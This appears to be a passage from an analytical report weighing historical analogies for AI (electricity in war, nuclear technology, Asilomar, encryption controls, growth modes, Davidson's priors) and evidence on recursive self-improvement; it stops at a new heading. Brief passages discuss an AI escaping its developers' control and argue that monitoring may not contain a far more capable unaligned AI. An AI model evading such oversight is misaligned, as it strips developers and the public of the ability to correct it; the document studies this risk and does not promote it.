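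Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong. They say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

Economic statistics do not yet provide strong evidence either way. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson observed that growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. The normal technology thesis predicts this, but it is also roughly what one would expect if AI self-improvement were still to come. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of self-improvement arriving by 2028 at 60 percent.

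### The restatement of November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said little about recursive self-improvement. They thought the field was nowhere close to it. They also thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design cannot remove them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and restated the view behind it. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. By late 2026, how to measure progress towards it had become their first research question. They have kept the 2025 claim that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress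 in capabilities.

They also have a new argument about where capabilities are growing. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and AI has improved rapidly on these. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture belongs with the easily checked tasks. The group plans to repeat its tests with newer models, so these first results are much weaker evidence about 2028 than about 2026.

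The restatement treats the obstacles to change as things people can work on. A sceptic about AI in medicine might say that AI can speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and then ask whether testing could become faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. This is sensible policy, but it weakens the historical comparison. If people can deliberately shorten the delays, past delays are a weaker guide to how long the next one will last.

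### A prediction about forecasting

The original essay includes a prediction specific enough to test. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most real-world tasks, unlike chess, people already perform close to the best possible, because the remaining error is due to chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not be better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

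The forecasting prediction still held in 2026, but only narrowly. The best available comparison is in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI soon leads to superintelligence. He rates forecasters on a scale where an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, loosely based on results from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The best AI system scores about 30, professional human forecasters about 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. Alexander says that all the figures are approximate and that some are guesses from rough calculations, but they favor the side he argues against.

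He also says that AI's accuracy is rising rapidly, and expects to know within a year or two whether it will level off near the human level. The case for levelling off comes from a 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on film receipts, perhaps because there was little left to predict.

Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain by using salary caps and draft rules to even out the teams. Geopolitics has no such rules, and forecasting skill seems to matter more there. A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Professionals on Metaculus improve on a constant guess of 50 percent by 0.13 points, while the markets in the sports study improved on it by 0.04. Alexander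 puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 percent.

Even that might look modest in practice. Alexander estimates possible ceilings for AI by analogy with earlier advances, and gets scores from 56 to 85. Suppose skilled people in a prediction market give an event a 50 percent chance, and it later happens. An AI at the low end of his range would have given it a 54 percent chance on average, and one at the high end 62 percent. The original prediction leaves open whether four points would count as meaningfully better. It also sets no deadline, so it can be proven wrong but never conclusively confirmed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve human forecasting too, so a fair test has to specify in advance which tools the people may use.

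If AI did far outperform people, that would weaken the claim that few tasks leave room for superhuman ability, which matters most for judging how powerful AI could become. The argument about slow adoption would still hold, because a government could have an excellent forecasting system and ignore it.

### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe, two scholars of international relations, apply the electricity comparison to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes war through many separate improvements, most of which arrive late, and that it also raises the industrial output that armies depend on.

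Early forecasters of electrical war mostly imagined a single decisive weapon. In 1896 one publication predicted that destructive electric rays would revolutionise warfare, and Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s Britain's Air Ministry was still worried enough about a German "death ray" to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought one unlikely and suggested working instead on radar, the detection of objects by radio. People also underrated less dramatic uses. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness whatever.

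Radio, searchlights and the electric firing of guns turned out to matter much more than rays. They spread slowly, partly for the kind of institutional reason Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Countries with strong electrical industries gained the most. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904 but had no leading electrical companies of its own. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans, who could read that army's marching orders, captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. General backwardness doesn't fully explain Russia's weakness in electrical technology, because Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that needed fewer kinds of skill.

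Ding and Dafoe conclude that people expect AI to transform war sooner than is likely and pay too much attention to autonomous weapons. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They present this as a rough guide. It rests on one case, and some AI systems can act autonomously, unlike electrical machinery such as dynamos. There is also some evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to raise productivity than the one before.

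A slow transformation can also include early shocks. Electricity was decades from its full military effect when British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, the German message whose exposure helped bring the United States into the First World War. The first modern submarine appeared in 1900, and little more than a decade later all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. A self-contained AI weapon, such as an autonomous drone, might spread as fast as the submarine did even if AI as a whole spreads as slowly as electricity did.

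## The case for nuclear technology and genetic engineering

The people who built the internet worried about privacy and information security but largely failed to foresee risks to human life. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, contrasts this with AI, which people have associated with danger to human safety from the beginning. AI shares this with nuclear fission and genetic engineering, where leading researchers recognised that a catastrophe was possible before anything had gone wrong.

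Physicists saw the first signs of fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in December 1938. Within a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, scientists or officials in Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were looking into a weapon or urging their governments to do so. Until August 1945, a forecaster looking for past cases would have found no fission bomb that had killed anyone. The physicists were right because they understood what a chain reaction could do, though one early fear, that a test would ignite the atmosphere, proved groundless.

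Several studies that Hatz reviewed compare the present to the years before 1945, when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. The suspicion that AI companies exaggerate to raise money applies less to academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in a 2023 warning that Vermeer cites.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear weapons kill people when somebody decides to use them, while nuclear power kills people through accidents at plants, so their records support different forecasts about AI.

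Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but Vermeer counts only ten that did, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Policymakers in the 1960s had feared that many more countries would get them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the danger remains, and a full-scale nuclear war might leave nobody able to learn from it. Someone forecasting from this record would expect a few governments to hold the most dangerous AI for decades, with a small chance each year of an enormous disaster.

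Nuclear power is a regulated industry with occasional serious accidents, such as the one at Chernobyl. Operators and regulators can study an accident of that size and change their procedures. If AI followed the same pattern, it would be a regulated industry that had some terrible failures and became safer after each one.

An AI that helps a government attack another country is more like a nuclear weapon, and one that makes a mistake while running a power grid is more like a reactor. An AI escaping its developers' control would be an accident, but it might do as much damage as a war, and the records of nuclear weapons and reactors include nothing like that.

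Civilian and military nuclear technology were also hard to keep apart. In 1953 the United States launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Vermeer thinks the programme probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of the system that now limits them. Separating civilian and military uses is harder with AI because the same model can often serve both.

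### The pause on recombinant DNA

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the genetic engineering case to a single planned experiment. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He later planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the part that involved *E. coli*.

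The work soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers found that a newly isolated enzyme cut DNA so as to leave "sticky" ends, which would join to the ends of any other DNA cut in the same way. When Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do at a conference in June 1973, the scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment:

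- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, by means of plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The committee's letter, quoted in *Trust in Science*, warned of infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance". The best-known fear was of gut bacteria that cause cancer. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that scientists also worried about new plant diseases and gut bacteria that could digest cellulose. Although nobody enforced the pause, she found that everyone observed it.

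About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should happen next. Many had little training in handling germs. When one panel proposed strict controls, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had worked with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a pause but now wanted to end it. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no risk at all. He also promoted "biological containment", which meant using only microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

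On the third evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists if their experiments hurt somebody. Berg later told Grace that the lawyers' talks had changed the outcome dramatically. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Fredrickson reports four or five votes against the statement as a whole, including Watson's. The principles listed in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* required scientists to plan containment as part of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Scientists continued to defer the most dangerous experiments.

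The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the following day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held months of public hearings. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that was stricter than the NIH guidelines and required regular inspections. The city still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is the idea that scientists can govern themselves. The Cambridge hearings suggest that this idea leaves out much of the history, including the public's role in regulating the research.

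The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By 2015 the rules placed few limits on the research, and students at good high schools were doing recombinant DNA experiments in class.

### Whether the fears were wrong or the precautions worked

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of genetic engineering experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This record alone doesn't show whether the case was a *false alarm* (a warning of a harm that good later evidence shows was not there) or an *averted harm* (a harm that people prevented by acting on a warning).

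Other evidence that Grace collected points to a false alarm. The harm did not appear after the NIH loosened the rules. Biologists also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. And one of the main precautions, the use of disabled *E. coli*, was weaker than its designers believed. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that these bacteria could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which is common in the gut and in sewers.

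This evidence is strongest for routine experiments. Scientists kept the most dangerous organisms tightly contained, so the good record shows much less about what those organisms would have done without containment.

A warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Berg recalled that the committee members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero. If they had estimated it at, say, one in a hundred, the most likely outcome would still have been no harm. Watson remembered the resulting delay as about two years.

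The conference spent its time on accidents that never happened. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda because they felt they had no control over it, though one of the conference's working groups warned that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and called for a treaty to ban it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer germs.

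Nuclear technology and genetic engineering are the two best-known technologies whose makers foresaw catastrophe, and their predictions had mixed results. The physicists were right that a bomb was possible, but the biologists were wrong about accidents. Both cases support taking deliberate misuse of AI seriously, but they offer much less guidance on whether AI will cause a catastrophe that nobody intends.

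Asilomar also doesn't show that similar precautions would be enough if the danger were real. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month and rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would delay that outbreak by only about a month.

She also compared Asilomar with the efforts in 2015 to prepare for AI. The AI efforts looked less promising because they aimed at dangers expected more than fifteen years ahead and fewer leading scientists in the field supported them. Both differences have since narrowed. Supporters now include Hinton and Bengio, who are among the most prominent AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project expected self-improving AI well within fifteen years.

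### What scholars take from nuclear history

Most of the works that Hatz reviewed concern weapons, and many of their lessons are about what failed, including secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Soviet physicists noticed the papers had become scarcer and took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety work until powerful AI is near, because ideas will leak and rivals will be too close for the developer to stop and do it then.

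International control also failed at first. Under the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations, countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much more successful. Benjamin Boudreaux thinks it became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. He expects no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to create such a balance by deterrence, with each power able to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligent AI.

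The studies of nuclear power are more optimistic. They propose that AI developers show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit, and that they report accidents and near misses. They also consider making operators liable for disasters and requiring them to carry insurance. These measures suit harms that a society can survive and study, but they would do little about a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war, after which insurers might not exist to pay claims.

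Hatz finds that the same doubts recur across the literature. Inspectors can't track AI as they track uranium, because AI is software. It changes quickly, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. No event has produced the agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima produced about the bomb. For these reasons, most of the studies that consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, also stress the limits of the idea. There is also only one nuclear history to learn from, so no one can tell which parts of it were luck.

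### Four precedents compared

Vermeer compared AI with four technologies that people already cite as models for governing it. His comparison covers only generative AI. The table gives his ratings and the kind of AI for which he thinks each precedent might be useful.

| Precedent | Serious risks | Military and civilian uses | Hard to develop | Physical parts to control | Kind of AI it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
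| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | Low risk |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Dangerous and easy to build, but mainly as a warning |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Dangerous and easy to build |

For low-risk AI, he suggests that governments fund research and leave most standards to the private sector, as the United States did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers the approach used for genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules.

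That approach depends on agreement. The 1974 pause involved a small community with similar views of the risk. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, despite public warnings and his own country's rules. A March 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, but even many of its signatories ignored it.

His rating of genetic engineering as having no military use reflects policy at the time of Asilomar. The Soviet programme shows how wrong that assumption turned out to be. If he had rated genetic engineering as having a military use, it would look more like the other dangerous technologies. His ratings are also about which rules could work, so they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

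### Copyable software and scarce chips

The history of encryption, the use of codes to protect information, should worry anyone who wants to control AI as governments control nuclear material. In the 1970s academics invented a form of strong encryption suited to commercial use. The US government feared losing its ability to intercept messages, so it treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption but did not stop determined users from getting it. American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and the weakened versions they made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. A National Academies report criticized the controls in 1996, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

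AI resembles encryption in the ways that made those controls fail. Private companies build it, businesses everywhere want to use it, and the finished product is a set of files. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model itself and can easily copy it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium or plutonium.

The usual reply is that governments can control the hardware instead. Developers train the most capable models on large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects and whose supply chain has few producers. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can therefore control chips in a way they cannot control data or algorithms, much as they limit who can build a bomb by controlling uranium and plutonium. Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries check each other's compliance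 with nuclear treaties, thinks inspectors could make the same task for AI no harder than those they have handled before, provided they concentrated on things like chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Chip controls can also do little once a developer has released a model's weights. They might limit how many copies people can run at once, since running each copy takes chips, but a single copy may be enough for some kinds of harm.

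The reply also holds only while dangerous models require unusual hardware. Vermeer warns that if developers learn to build them on ordinary computers, governments may have nothing physical left to control, and strict rules could repeat the damage done by the controls on encryption.

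## The case that AI differs in kind from past technologies

Electricity and the atomic bomb changed what people could do, but people still did the research that led to the next invention. Those who think AI differs in kind expect it to take over research, including research on AI itself. They therefore compare it to the rare developments that affected how fast everything else could change. The usual examples are the rise of farming and industry, and some writers add the evolution of human intelligence.

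On this view, electricity is too small a comparison. It helped industrial economies keep growing by a few percent a year, whereas the shift from farming to industry multiplied the growth rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure these breaks in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He took estimates of world output over two million years, most of which economists had derived from population size, and fitted a curve of successive *growth modes*. Output doubles at regular intervals within a mode, and each new mode doubles much faster than the last. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains before humans existed. The doubling times below come from his May 2000 revision, and the speed-ups are calculated from them.

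| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His doubling time for industry is shorter because he models the shift from farming as slow and still unfinished.

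If the next speed-up is like one of these three, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a change likely within a century and mentioned predictions that computers would replace most human labour. He acknowledged that this sounded fantastic, but replied that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. In the final version's abstract, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days.

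Three speed-ups can't support much more than that. Only two of them are changes in economic growth, since the earliest compares output with brain size. Even if all three were random draws from a single distribution, a fourth draw would have a one in four chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest, so it would fall outside the range of the other three half the time.

The range also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson tried a simpler curve that fit the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and it gives doubling times for the next mode from under three weeks to four years. When he used only the data up to 1900, the simpler curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the curve he preferred predicted 22-fold.

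His dates are even less reliable. If output grew as much in the industrial era as it had under hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other comparisons gave dates from 2067 to 2120. A critic on the blog Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced Hanson's steps with a smooth curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Using data back to 10,000 BC, he estimated that the growth rate is roughly proportional to output raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so output in the model becomes infinite on a definite date. When Roodman allowed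 for random shocks, the median date was 2047.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could rise steeply, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. Curves of this kind have predicted dates poorly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had slowed long before it. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is slower than when Hanson wrote, although his curve implied that growth would speed up.

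Data on the distant past are also very uncertain. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* thought "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to ordinary argument.

Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy draws a more modest conclusion in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* He points out that growth has sped up before and that nobody fully understands why, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. This is a reasonable use of the record, but it leaves open what would cause the acceleration. Showing that AI could cause it requires an argument about how AI works.

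### Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

Scott Alexander made this case in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, where he disputes six of their claims. He expects recursive self-improvement to produce systems so capable that the pair's estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter.

Alexander disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly. He thinks they looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. His forecast also needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. His argument is strong for AI companies, which face little regulation and are skilled at using their own products.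 It is weaker for everyone else, because it relies partly on superintelligent AI persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

*AI can learn from the real world only so fast.* Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Alexander infers that the software took so long because it needed far more data than a person does, and he sees no reason that should remain true. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that evolution may already have given learners much of the skill, such as balance. If so, a teenager's progress doesn't show how quickly software could learn from the same amount of practice.

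*Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.* Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale. Alexander grants that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. He also sees no reason why ability should stop at the best human level, since exceptional people keep surpassing earlier ones. The same reader noted that athletes break records by smaller and smaller margins, as one would expect near a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves answer that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so better AI makes people more capable too.

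Alexander doubts that monitoring and restrictions would be enough to control an unaligned AI much more capable than humans. He accepts that they will help while AI is close to human level, and that they would give people more time. Ordinary computer security keeps out most criminals, but a spy agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

*Some risks are too speculative to guide policy.* Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. They put catastrophic misalignment in this group and nuclear war outside it, and they say that AI risk has no useful reference class. Alexander replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. He also recalls early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth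 in COVID-19 cases and others trusted the base rate because the world seldom changes quickly. The extrapolators were right, but one pandemic isn't enough evidence that they usually are, and Alexander himself mentions the unfounded scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. His better point is that being uncertain about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it didn't exist.

*Distant risks can wait.* Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been futile to plan for electricity. They don't say how long the world they describe will last. Alexander guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, and argues that some modest preparation would be worthwhile even on that timescale. He gives the example of antibiotic resistance, which doctors could have slowed by prescribing less freely decades ago.

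Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer point by point because they thought Alexander had misjudged where they disagree. On self-improvement, they still hold that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In law, faster work may lead each side to do more of it, with little benefit to society.

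This answer is more convincing about the economy than about safety. AI could improve enormously inside a few companies while hospitals and courts changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about productivity, but the companies would still have to control what they had built, and slow change elsewhere wouldn't help them do it. Whether AI can speed up its own improvement therefore matters a great deal for safety.

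### Whether self-improvement would accelerate

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers find still better algorithms, and the cycle repeats.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more of this work gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that it will be gradual, but points out that a continuous curve can still be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

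The loop could also slow down. Suppose one round of improvement doubles the speed of research. If the next round requires one and a half times as much research, it will take three quarters as long, and progress will accelerate. If it requires three times as much, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow even though AI is improving itself.

Later rounds might take longer for several reasons. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a thousand researchers can't always work a thousand times faster than one. Data may also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Davidson told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way." Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is already real but won't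 lead to a sudden take-off.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on how far AI has taken over its own development. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

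In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents researched how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at deciding which problems to work on. It argues that this may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells Claude.

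An independent test gave a less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a new training method as good as a recently published one, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents, which had not seen that method, ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published method's gains. The test covered only one method, so another might have given a different figure.

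Wen (2026) explains in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at producing the next improvement, not just to improve repeatedly. Wen's survey found some systems that do this in limited settings, but no reliable acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* noted in late November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

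AI is therefore speeding up AI research, but people are still involved. This doesn't count against Alexander's forecast yet, because his window of two to ten years runs from 2027 to 2035.

### Davidson's estimate from ambitious research goals

Some forecasters have tried to estimate when powerful AI will arrive without judging how close it is. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and asked what chance this person should give AGI of arriving by 2036. Each year the person learns how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson's definition of AGI requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

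Davidson began with a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this rule, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036. But it also implies that the founders of the field had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, although ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly.

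Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, *p*. In the version he mostly uses, a forecaster who sets *p* at 1/300 reasons as if one of 300 earlier attempts had succeeded. Every year of failure adds one more attempt, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

To get the chance over several years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each year. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within *m* more years comes to

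*m* / (*n* + *m* − 1 + 1/*p*).

Seventy years have passed since 1956. For the ten years to 2036, *n* is 70, *m* is 10, and the formula becomes 10/(79 + 1/*p*):

- if *p* is 1/100, the chance is 10/179, or 5.6 percent;
- if *p* is 1/300, it is 10/379, or 2.6 percent;
- if *p* is 1/1000, it is 10/1079, or 0.9 percent.

These three values cover the range Davidson favoured, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He reached this estimate by considering four reference classes. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each class over the same ten years.

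| Reference class | Davidson's value for *p* | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

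Davidson found the class of ambitious technologies the most informative. It includes 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and he tried to allow for this in his conservative figure. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. For the class of technologies that transform society, he assumed only two past cases.

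The choice of reference class affects the estimate more than the seventy years of failure do. If *p* is 1/300, those years lower the annual chance only to 1/370, and if *p* is 1/1000, they lower it to 1/1070. Two people who agree about everything that has happened since 1956 can still give estimates of the chance of AGI in the next ten years that differ sixfold, because one compares AGI with projects that usually take decades and the other with projects that usually take centuries.

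In 2021 Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted only calendar years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' years of work, and 15 percent when he counted the computing power used to train AI. The last two were higher because he expected research work and computing power to grow quickly. His overall estimate, which also allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built, was about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining Davidson's method, called it useless, arguing that a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning.

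Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for forecasters to adjust as they learned more. His formula counts the years since 2020 as six more failures, so it makes AGI slightly less likely in any given year than before. It doesn't account for the progress AI made in that time, which includes writing most of Anthropic's code and proving the local smoothing conjecture. Davidson had warned that his near-term figures were too high because the AI of 2021 was so far from AGI. The much more capable systems of 2026 are a reason to think the formula's figures are now too low.

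How much to raise these estimates is a matter of judgement. Suppose somebody thinks the AI progress seen by 2026 would be twenty times as likely if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 as it would be otherwise. Their estimate would rise from 2.6 to 35 percent if they had set *p* at 1/300, from 5.6 to 54 percent at 1/100, and from 0.9 to 16 percent at 1/1000. The factor of twenty is only an illustration. A real one would have to come from evidence about AI itself, such as whether agents in tests like Owen and Bye's start to match the methods that human researchers invent.

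## The case against relying on any single class

Davidson tried to choose his reference classes fairly and explained each choice, but his estimates still differed severalfold. Someone who picks a class during an argument has even more freedom. Critics therefore suspect that, for a case as unusual as AI, people usually settle on an answer first, then find a class that supports it.

### The 2010 dispute

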